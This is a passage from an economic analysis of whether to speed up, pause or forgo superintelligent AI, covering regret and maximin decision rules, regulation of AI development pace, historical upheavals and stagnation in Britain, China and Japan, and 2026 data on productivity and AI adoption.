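A person can lose at most 40 years by going ahead, but she can miss out on 1,360 by standing still, so the rule favours going ahead. If success brought only 60 years, she could miss out on 20 by standing still, and the rule would favour standing still. The choice changes when success brings 80 years, twice what she has now.

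If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, an expected-value calculation changes its answer at the same point, because half of 80 is 40. When there are only two options and two situations, and each option is best in one situation, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at even odds. Someone who uses minimax regret because she refuses to guess the chance of catastrophe therefore acts as if she had guessed 50 per cent. Sunstein calls it "essentially arbitrary" to treat unknown probabilities as equal, and in this simple case his objection also applies to minimax regret.

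Savage also applied the rule to groups. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) explains his idea that the chosen policy leaves no member with a large regret, so nobody will feel that it was a serious mistake. That is hard to achieve here. In the family from the earlier example, the grandmother has 10 years left and the granddaughter has 60. Suppose that everyone would live another 100 years if the technology succeeded. The granddaughter could lose 60 years by going ahead, and the grandmother could miss out on 90 by standing still. The rule therefore favours going ahead, but the granddaughter could fairly call that a serious mistake if it killed her.

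Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, instead describes how people choose when they have probabilities but dread discovering that another option would have been better. Averaging the regrets would not change any decision, because the option with the lowest expected regret also has the lowest expected cost, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Loomes and Sugden therefore assume that large regrets count disproportionately, which would lead people to accept more risk for large prizes and less for small ones. If the weight grew with the square of the shortfall, the risk cutoff for a 1,400-year life would rise from 97.1 to 99.9 per cent, and the cutoff for a 60-year life would fall from 33 to 20 per cent (calculated here).

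### Maximin

Maximin, another rule that needs no probabilities, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going ahead is immediate death, and the worst outcome of standing still is 40 more years of life. Maximin therefore favours standing still, whether success would bring 60 years, 1,400 or a million.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he thinks it attractive under certain conditions. His later article uses three conditions proposed by the philosopher John Rawls: people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first and third. Whether it meets the second depends on what people value. Cautious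 people gain little from extra wealth, so a cautious person who expected nothing else from AI might reasonably use maximin, but a person who expected AI to let them live for centuries would give up far too much by using it.

Maximin also depends on stagnation being safe. If a nuclear war could kill everyone at once in a world without superintelligence, both options have a worst outcome of zero and maximin gives no answer. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* describes the same problem for a regulator, whose worst-case result is zero or less under any policy. Minimax regret works better here because it counts only losses that a different choice would have avoided. A war that would happen under either option gives no reason to prefer one of them.

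Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with maximin on random problems with two equally likely situations, three options and losses between 0 and 1. The average loss was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under maximin (0.343). None of the problems included an outcome like extinction, so the result is weak evidence about AI.

### Adding the option to wait

The first table leaves out the choice that most people who worry about AI actually want, which is to go ahead later. Suppose that people could wait ten years while researchers make AI safer, and that in one possible situation those ten years are exactly what prevents disaster. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, a person who waits can expect 1,099 years if the launch then succeeds, because she may die before it happens. (The figures are calculated here.)

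| | Safe now | Safe only after ten years | Never safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1,400 (0) | 0 (1,099) | 0 (40) | 1,099 |
| Wait ten years, then go | 1,099 (301) | 1,099 (0) | 9 (31) | 301 |
| Never go | 40 (1,360) | 40 (1,059) | 40 (0) | 1,360 |

The largest regret of going now rises from 40 years to 1,099, because a person killed by AI here also loses the long life she would probably have had if people had been patient. In the first table, she lost only the 40 years she would have had anyway. Waiting has by far the smallest maximum regret, and its advantage grows with a more realistic death rate. At the current worldwide rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, the most she could lose by waiting is 98 years instead of 301.

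This apparently strong argument for a pause depends largely on how the table is built. If the option to wait is removed, the largest regret of going now falls back to 40, even though AI is just as dangerous. Economists have known since Savage's paper that, under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between two others even if nobody chooses the added one.

The rule can give odd results. Suppose that engineers have one design for a superintelligence, which will either give everyone 1,400 years or kill them all. The rule favours building it, as in the first table. Then a rival team offers a second design that works only if the first would fail, and kills everyone otherwise. Each design now has a largest regret of 1,400 years, since choosing the wrong one forfeits everything the other would have brought. Standing still has a largest regret of 1,360, so the rule now favours standing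 still. Adding the second design has reversed the decision to build the first, even though the rule doesn't favour the second design either. An expected-value calculation with fixed probabilities would not switch from the first design to standing still because a second design was added.

Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a public project can game the rule by choosing what to propose. In a debate about AI, opponents of a launch could insist on listing an untested alternative, and developers could leave out a pause as politically impossible. The list of situations matters just as much. Waiting wins only because the table includes the middle column, and it would win even if the chance that ten years would make the difference were one in a million. Without that column, going now has a largest regret of 40 and wins again. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often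 replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin under Rawls's conditions, would consider only credible threats. That is sensible, but deciding which threats are credible already involves roughly judging their probability.

### Worst-case rules for the pace of AI

Economists have used minimax regret to study decisions about new technology. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) cites work by Malladi on the best rules for approving innovations. But recent formal work on how fast AI should advance uses worst-case guarantees instead.

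Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying a leading laboratory by more than 12 months, so that no rival overtakes it. The regulator does not know how much protection safety research will produce. Gan's scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the laboratory develops top-level AI at full speed in 18 months. To stay under the cap, researchers must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of the laboratory's computing power. The laboratory has 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted delay), so the regulator cannot meet both limits if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

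Gan then describes a plan that nearly reaches this limit. The laboratory spends the first months on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves more for safety work. If all the spare computing power goes into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent even at the lowest productivity for which the guarantee holds. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the laboratory's services over five years. These percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. A regulator using this method doesn't need a probability, but she does have to decide the lowest productivity safety research could have, and her guarantee fails if the true figure is lower.

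Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how a regulator should restrain a firm that knows more than she does and may care less about harm to others. People learn about a technology by using it more widely, which may be impossible to undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The worst case covers only what the firm might know and want. The regulator still sets the cap using her initial probability that the technology is good, and the more likely she thinks danger is, the lower the cap should be. The proof therefore supports speed limits in general but doesn't show how strict one for AI should be.

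The same caution appears less formally in online debates. *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people who are unsure about every option should look for the least bad outcome instead of the best one, and discusses whether to pause AI. But people disagree about which outcome is least bad. A parent may most fear that launching an AI will kill their young children, while a cancer patient may most fear dying before a pause ends.

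### What a future self would regret

Bezos's test suits choices that people survive. If Amazon had failed, he would have lost money and looked for another job, and at 80 he could have judged whether the attempt was worthwhile. If the 40-year-old woman supports a launch with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and then imagines looking back at 80, she can only imagine a world in which the launch succeeded, because extinction would leave nobody to look back. The older self she pictures would have nothing to regret, even if the risk had been 99 per cent.

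If the woman opposes the launch, she can easily imagine regretting it. She may die at 78 of a disease that AI could have cured a year later, and her daughter may spend decades blaming the delay. The personal test is therefore biased towards going ahead. Minimax regret avoids this bias because it counts the years lost to extinction even if nobody is left to miss them.

Present feelings of loss can also conflict with expected value. *Mourning a life without AI* says that AI will more likely than not kill every human within 20 years. Its writer still expects a far better life on average than in a world without recent AI progress, because there is some chance of living happily for billions of years. Yet the writer grieves for the family life in a familiar world that now seems unlikely. Someone who chose by anticipated regret might refuse this gamble even though it has the higher expected value.

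In studies published in 1994, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people tend to regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. When they asked adults to look back over their lives, about three-quarters said they regretted what they had not done more than what they had done. Gilovich and other colleagues later found a similar tendency in China, Japan and Russia. In 2022, Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies with nearly a thousand Americans. Three showed the same pattern, but with weaker effects, and the fourth did not.

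Bezos's question about age 80 draws on long-term regret, which favors action more than short-term regret does. Gilovich and Medvec's explanations for this pattern also assume that people survive the action. People can often repair a bad decision or find some good in it, such as children they love from an unhappy marriage, but they can keep imagining what a missed opportunity might have brought. Nobody could repair human extinction or find any good in it, so the pattern is poor evidence that people should prefer to act when the action could kill everyone.

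What a person regrets also depends on the life she has lived. After a successful launch, the woman might at 80 have friends and interests that exist only because of AI, and be glad of the choice. If technology stagnated instead, she might have grandchildren who would otherwise never have been born, and be glad of that choice too. Since she would approve in either case, her approval cannot show which future is better.

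### Attachment to the present

People's attachment to the life they have may distort their judgement before they choose, as well as afterwards. A commenter on *The other side of the tidal wave*, an essay about life after AI, suspected its author of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are because they are familiar. The commenter thought the essay would read much the same if "industrial revolution" replaced "AI", even though most people would rather live now than before it.

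Bostrom and Ord proposed a more careful check in 2006, called the reversal test. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should ask whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is the best. Under this test, H.F., who proposes 10,000 years without radical new technology, has to explain why people should stop at today's level and not at the level of 1950. A person who would hate to lose antibiotics and modern surgery needs a reason to think that the next comparable advance would be worth less.

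She may have a good reason. The risks here are lopsided because extinction, unlike slow progress, cannot be reversed, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the disruption and risks of a change can justify keeping things as they are. They therefore devised a second version, the double reversal test, which sets aside the disruption of changing. It could be adapted to lifespan with a case in which pollution is about to shorten every life by 40 years, and doctors offset it with a permanent treatment that adds 40. Later the pollution clears, and people live 40 years longer than they do now. Anyone who would keep the treatment does not object to longer lives as such. Her remaining objections to rapid change are its danger and disruption, which the reversal test cannot measure.

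### What regret adds

The result of minimax regret depends mostly on the values people put into it. In the two-option table, the answer depends on how many years success would bring and whose lost years count. Suppose extinction would also prevent future generations from living, and their lives are worth more than 1,320 years for each person alive today. The rule then favours standing still even when success brings 1,400 years (calculated here, assuming that those generations would live equally well without superintelligence). The rule itself contributes only the weight it gives to the largest possible loss, however unlikely, and that weight is hard to defend for anyone with even rough evidence about probabilities.

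Choosing by regret is useful in practice because it requires a table of the options. If the table includes only launching now and never launching, the possible loss from haste appears to be 40 years per person. With waiting added, it is more than a thousand years, and people can then debate whether ten years of safety work would really make the difference.

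## What past upheavals and stagnations did to people

After past upheavals, incomes usually rose in the end, but many people lost their jobs, savings or health first, and a thirty-year transition takes up most of a working life. The models of Jones and Bostrom don't include such mixed outcomes, because in them AI either succeeds for everyone or kills everyone. Some countries have gone decades with little growth and remained comfortable.

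### The cost of ordinary ups and downs

Economists usually measure the harm of volatility with a method devised by Robert Lucas. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 address to the American Economic Association, Lucas imagines a consumer whose spending fluctuates around a rising trend. He asks how much of that spending she would give up to eliminate the fluctuations.

From 1947 to 2001, American consumption per person typically strayed about 3.2 per cent from its trend. Suppose the consumer spends 3.2 per cent more than the trend in half of all years and 3.2 per cent less in the other half. With log utility (a gamma of 1), the good years add slightly less than the bad years take away:

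½ × (log 1.032 + log 0.968) = −0.0005

Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would be equally well off if her consumption were perfectly stable but 0.05 per cent lower, a difference of about $20 a year.

Lucas's general formula covers other values of gamma. Let each year's consumption equal its trend times a random shock that averages 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the shock's logarithm. Now multiply the risky consumption by 1 + λ, with λ just large enough to make the consumer indifferent between it and the smooth trend. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, then

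(1 + λ)^(1−γ) × e^(−γ(1−γ)σ²/2) = 1

Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 − γ leaves

λ ≈ ½ × γ × σ²

With a σ of 0.032 and a γ of 1, the cost is again 0.05 per cent. Lucas says economists use values of γ from 1 to 4, and even at 4 the cost is only 0.2 per cent.

Barlevy (2003), in *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth*, reports Lucas's estimate that a consumer with log utility would give up as much as 20 per cent of her consumption every year to raise growth permanently by one percentage point. That is roughly 400 times what removing all ordinary fluctuations is worth to her. The figure is so large because growth compounds. If she discounts the future at about 5 per cent a year, the average future year, weighted by how much she cares about it, is 19 years away. By then an extra point of growth has raised consumption by about a fifth.

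Greater risk aversion narrows this gap but does not close it. At a gamma of 2, raising growth from 2 to 3 per cent is worth about 13 per cent of consumption, and swings would have to be eleven times as large as the post-war ones to cancel the gain. At a gamma of 3, the multiple is about eight. (Both multiples are calculated here from Lucas's formula.) If rapid change only made ordinary recessions bigger, volatility would be a poor reason to prefer stagnation.

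### Deep and lasting losses

Ordinary recessions are mild compared with what can go wrong. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2009) includes the chance of economic collapses such as those of the world wars and the Great Depression. Barro set risk aversion (gamma) at 3 to 4 because that range fits the high returns that investors demand for holding shares. In his model, society would willingly give up around 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, but much less to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

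*Disasters Everywhere*, a study of advanced economies since 1870, finds that ordinary recessions are closer to Barro's disasters. Every business cycle is lopsided, with bad years much worse than a bell curve would predict. Even people with low risk aversion would give up about 15 per cent of consumption to avoid such cycles. This undermines Lucas's formula, which assumes a bell curve and shocks that soon pass.

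The table below shows how much risk of disaster people would accept in exchange for rapid growth. It uses the same type of utility function to compare steady growth of 2 per cent with growth of 10 per cent that carries a yearly chance of a permanent loss, after which growth continues from the lower level. Each entry, calculated for this report, is the highest yearly chance of loss at which the faster path is still better.

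| Permanent loss of consumption | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| 60 per cent | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 90 per cent | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.16% |

Cautious people care much more about how large the worst losses are than about how often incomes swing. A person with a gamma of 3 would accept losing 30 per cent of her consumption about once every six years in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year, which makes up such a loss in less than four years. But she would refuse the same growth if it carried more than a 1-in-600 yearly chance of losing 90 per cent.

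### Losses that fall on a few

National averages do not show how much some households lose. The typical swing of 3.2 per cent could come from one household in ten, chosen at random, whose consumption swings by 32 per cent while everyone else's stays on trend. With log utility, the expected loss to each household would then be 0.54 per cent of consumption by this report's calculation, ten times Lucas's figure.

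*The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization* (Barlevy, 2005) reviews two decades of replies to Lucas. Workers who lose a job in a recession often return at lower wages, which stay low for years, and many households have no savings to fall back on. Allowing for both facts raises the average cost of post-war cycles to as much as 2.5 per cent of consumption. Households with little or no savings would give up between 4 and 7 per cent of their consumption to avoid the cycles. Yet Krusell and Smith, in one of the studies reviewed, find that most households do slightly better with the cycles than without them.

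The largest loss in Barlevy's total comes from volatility slowing growth. Firms gain less from an extra investment in a boom than they lose by cancelling one in a slump, so uneven investment produces less growth than the same amount spread evenly. Barlevy estimates that steady investment would have raised American growth from 2 to about 2.35 per cent a year, which is worth 7.5 to 8 per cent of consumption. Barlevy's estimate of the total loss from post-war volatility exceeds 10 per cent of consumption, or about half the value of Lucas's extra point of growth.

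Other economists think that growth requires some volatility. Jovanovic argues that firms have to try new ideas, some of which fail badly, so a government that stopped the experiments to prevent the failures would cause stagnation. Barlevy points out that even in Jovanovic's model, people would be better off if something cushioned the failures. This supports insuring people against the effects of rapid change rather than stopping it, although it assumes that the failures are small enough to insure.

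Workers who lose their jobs can lose more than income. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. Some of them left in the early and mid-1980s as their firms cut at least 30 per cent of their workforce. In the year after these men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than that of similar men who had not lost theirs. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that difference lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

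Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers first, which would produce the same pattern. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore also compared whole firms, counting the men who stayed along with those who left, and the results agreed. The displaced men's earnings remained 15 to 20 per cent lower in the long run, which Sullivan and von Wachter estimate could explain half to three-quarters of the lasting rise in deaths. Displacement had little effect on workers close to retirement age.

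Pennsylvania had an unusually severe recession, and the evidence from Europe is mixed. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) finds that Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988 had a 44 per cent higher risk of death over the next four years. A Dutch study, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, finds that sudden closures raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. A Finnish study that Sullivan and von Wachter cite found no effect. European workers usually keep their health insurance and often lose less income, but the Swedish figures suggest that a generous welfare state does not remove the danger.

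These losses can be compared with the risks in Bostrom's models. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, losing 1 to 1.5 years reduces life expectancy as much as a 2.5 to 3.8 per cent chance of immediate death. If rapid change displaced half of all workers and each of them lost that many years, the average worker would lose 0.5 to 0.75 years (calculated here). A medical advance that added one year to everyone's life would outweigh the loss on average, though the displaced workers would still be worse off. The estimate may be too low for an upheaval of that size, because the Pennsylvanian men were looking for work when most people still had jobs.

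### Britain from 1780 to 1840

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of growth that bypassed most people. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019). Allen calls the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1844. A labourer who worked from 1800 until his death in 1840 would have seen output per worker rise by more than a third while his own wage stagnated.

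Profits took most of the gain. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that profits took a growing share of national income from both workers and landowners. Allen argues that new machines made capital more valuable, and that its owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines. On this account, inequality helped to pay for industrialisation, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output per worker.

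Low wages were only part of the hardship. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, as people crowded into places without clean water or sewers. Other historians dispute both the wage and mortality figures. Gregory Clark's data, for example, show larger wage gains than the series Allen uses.

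Without the machines, wages might also have fallen instead of staying flat. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries much smaller increases had pushed wages down. Someone born in 1780 could reasonably have preferred to live through less upheaval, but her great-grandchildren gained enormously from industrialization.

The Industrial Revolution was slow, with output per worker growing by about 0.6 per cent a year over those six decades. If AI compressed the same changes into six years, the pause in wages might also shrink to six years, but only if investment, housing and labour laws adjusted ten times faster too. If those adjustments took as long as before, workers could wait decades for their share of a much larger gain. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, reports that average real wages in Britain and America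 rose during most of the past four centuries, and treats the years since 1970 as a second period of flat wages and rising inequality. Such pauses are therefore not the normal result of progress, but they have happened more than once.

### China from 1990 to 2010

Consumption per person in China rose about fourfold between 1990 and 2010, or 7 per cent a year. In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues compared several series of surveys and found no matching rise in life satisfaction. It fell during the 1990s, reached its lowest point in the early 2000s and then partly recovered. On the ten-point scale of the World Values Survey, the average dropped from about 7.3 in 1990 to 6.5 in 2001, and was about 6.8 in 2007.

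Easterlin and colleagues blame unemployment and the loss of the safety net. State firms had given urban workers a job for life, often with housing, health care and a pension. When the government restructured these firms, tens of millions of people lost their jobs, and many also lost these benefits. Satisfaction fell among the poorest third of the population and rose among the richest third.

By contrast, in Jones's utility function with a gamma of 2, a fourfold rise in consumption lifts the utility of a year of life from 6 to 6.75, or by an eighth. The function leaves out security and relative standing, which the Chinese surveys suggest are important. But people may also judge their lives by higher standards as they get richer, and the earliest survey probably overrepresented city dwellers, who had the most security to lose.

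Other measures of life in China improved greatly over those two decades. Life expectancy rose from about 69 to 75 years, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about two-thirds to a tenth on one World Bank measure. Measured in quality-adjusted life-years, the period was almost certainly a success. Someone who gives most weight to how people felt about their lives at the time could disagree, at least about the 1990s.

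Russia's planned economy collapsed before new institutions could replace it, and male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. China's economy kept growing throughout its reforms. Both countries changed quickly, so speed alone does not explain why Russia's upheaval was so much deadlier.

### Japan after 1990

Japan is the usual example of a rich country that stopped growing. After a boom in shares and property ended around 1990, output per person grew by just under 1 per cent a year for three decades, and average real wages barely moved. Yet life expectancy rose from 79 years in 1990 to 84 in 2019, crime stayed very low, and trains, hospitals and schools continued to work well. The 40-year-old woman from the earlier examples could live fairly well in such a country.

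Japan's slowdown hurt some people more than others. Firms protected their existing staff by hiring fewer young people, and many who finished their education between about 1993 and 2005 spent years in insecure jobs. Suicides jumped from about 24,000 in 1997 to almost 33,000 in 1998, after a banking crisis, and stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. The timing suggests that a sudden shock triggered the rise, although slow growth may have made it harder for people to recover.

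Japan is weak evidence about technological stagnation, because its technology kept improving. Its people gained the internet, smartphones and new cancer drugs, many of them invented abroad. Much of the economic slowdown came from an ageing population. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated in 2023 that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1991 to 2019, close to the American rate of 1.6 per cent. During the slowdown, Japan's output per person still grew faster than Britain's output per worker did during the Industrial Revolution.

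The case does show that people can live long and safe lives with slow growth if they are already rich. A poor country that stopped at its present income would also keep its present child mortality. And if the whole world stopped inventing, no country could import better medicine.

### Stagnation and zero-sum politics

Even comfortable stagnation might be unstable if it turns people against each other. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. People compare their income with what they used to have and with what others have. When most people are doing better than before, they care less about how they rank and are more willing to let outsiders or poorer groups catch up. When incomes stagnate, one person can move up only if somebody else moves down.

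Friedman supports this with long histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, in which growth tends to bring wider rights and stagnation tends to bring hostility to minorities and immigrants. But he acknowledges that the Great Depression was a major exception in America, where it led to the New Deal and broader social protection. In Germany the same depression helped bring Hitler to power. The cases are so few and so different that it is hard to separate the effect of growth from other influences.

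For a more direct test, Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva asked about 20,000 Americans whether one group's gains come at the expense of others. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, first released in 2023, found that people whose families had risen less from one generation to the next were more likely to think so. In surveys from many countries, the economists also found more zero-sum thinking among people who had grown up in times of slow growth.

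This is good evidence for the first step of Friedman's argument, that people who have experienced stagnation tend to see the world as zero-sum. There is less evidence for the second step, that politics then gets worse. In the American survey, zero-sum thinkers favour tighter limits on immigration, but also more redistribution and affirmative action. Whether that makes politics worse depends on one's political views. The findings are also correlations, and families that failed to rise may differ in other ways from those that did.

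Japan fits the theory poorly. Its democracy remained stable through thirty years of slow growth, mostly under the same party. An anti-immigration party, Sanseito, did win 14 seats in the upper house in July 2025, but prices had risen faster than wages for the previous three years, so falling living standards are as good an explanation as slow growth.

Upheaval can also damage politics. In a 2016 study of more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870, Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that the vote share of far-right parties typically rose by about 30 per cent after a financial crisis, with no comparable rise after ordinary recessions. Friedman's mechanism works only if most people share in the growth. British workers in the 1810s, whose wages stagnated while factory owners grew rich, had good reason to see the economy as zero-sum, and some smashed the machines.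 His argument therefore favours steady, widely shared growth over both stagnation and a boom that doesn't benefit most people.

### Cooperation when the rules keep changing

Rapid change could also weaken cooperation among people who lose no income. People keep promises partly because they expect to deal with each other again under rules they understand. If new technology keeps changing what each side gains by cheating, people may stop trusting those rules before new ones form.

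In a standard game, two people who cooperate get 3 each per round. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 once, but this destroys trust, and both get 1 in every later round. Let p be the chance that they will meet again on the same terms. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − p), and cheating is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well as cheating only if p is at least one-half.

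If technology made such relationships obsolete after one year on average instead of ten, p would fall from 99 to 92 per cent for two firms that trade every month, and cooperation would still clearly be the better choice. For two governments that check each other's treaty compliance once a year, p would fall from 90 to 37 per cent, and cheating would become the better choice (calculated here). Rapid change should therefore do the most damage where the parties meet rarely and struggle to check on each other, which is truer of arms control than of everyday trade. More frequent inspections would help, if the governments could agree on them.

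Both sides in the game know the payoffs, but in a real upheaval they might misjudge what a new weapon can do or how a rival will respond to it. Some who make this argument point to the First World War, when governments relied on alliances and war plans suited to older, less deadly weapons. They accept that technology has often helped cooperation, as container shipping and telecommunications did after 1945, but note that those changes were gradual or fairly predictable.

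One proposal held that society needs 5 to 10 years to absorb an advance as large as ChatGPT, because students, employees and governments plan over periods of that length, and that releasing a better model within months brings extra disruption without extra benefit. Critics replied that a technology can appear quickly and still spread slowly. They expected firms to skip the older model, much as poor countries skipped landlines for mobile phones, so the better model would have larger effects but over roughly the same number of years. They added that people had made similar predictions about steam engines and electric motors, and economies had adapted.

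The reply is convincing for offices and factories, where habits and contracts slow change. It is less convincing for rival armies, which have strong reasons to adopt a new weapon at once. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing worldwide came in 1963, 18 years after the first bomb and one year after the Cuban missile crisis. If weapons had developed ten times faster and diplomacy had not, several more generations of weapons would have arrived before the treaty.

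Virginia Postrel defends constant experiment in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), but she thinks such experiment depends on commitments that people can understand and enforce over time. So even a strong supporter of open-ended change wants stable rules. The disagreement is about whether such rules can survive AI, and the gradual changes of the past provide little evidence about that.

### Faster and more dangerous than any precedent

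Of the three cases, China's growth of 7 per cent a year is the closest to the AI scenarios, but it is still slow by comparison. At the 30 per cent that Growiec and Prettner assume, incomes would quadruple in just over five years instead of twenty. A laid-off worker would have less time to retrain, but growth might also make her richer sooner. China was also largely adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already tested, whereas a world led by AI would have no country ahead of it to copy.

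None of the three cases carried a risk of human extinction either. The people who suffered in Britain's industrial towns had descendants who became far richer, which is the main reason most people now think the Industrial Revolution was worthwhile. A failed launch of superintelligence would leave no descendants to benefit. The success of past upheavals is therefore a reason to expect that survivors of rapid change would eventually gain from it, but we can't use it to estimate how likely people are to survive.

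Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a danger to everyone, but eighty years without a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small. If a danger had killed everyone in the past, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors would find a clean record whether the risk had been small or large. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias an "anthropic shadow".

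## What deployed AI shows about growth, health and danger

Jones's and Bostrom's models give their most favourable results when they assume that AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year, at least halves mortality, and carries a risk of catastrophe that is low or that researchers can steadily reduce. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by the end of 2026 there were four years of data to compare with these assumptions.

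### Growth

American workers produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour grew 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

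AI cannot have caused all of the 0.7 percentage point improvement, because the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Even if it had, the improvement would be less than a tenth of the gap between 2 and 10 per cent growth.

Productivity headlines often use quarterly growth converted to a yearly rate. Reuters' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reported that this rate was 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but that output per hour was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year before.

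US output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annualised rate of 37.4 per cent in the government's first estimate. Building a data centre adds to GDP, except for the value of any imported chips, even if its computers never make anyone more productive.

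Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to a chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Using the same survey, Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share had reached about 41 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. Earlier figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", whereas it now covers any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

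Other measures give much higher figures. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But in that figure, a firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer business functions.

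*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

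### More code than software

Programmers were among the first to adopt AI, and their work leaves detailed records. If AI were about to multiply output, the effect should appear first in software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that developers submit for checking. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The bundles also got larger, so the developers had not reached the target by splitting up their work.

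Only part of this increase can be credited to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, the increase fell from 2.09-fold to 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use, however. The company gave its staff unlimited access to commercial AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

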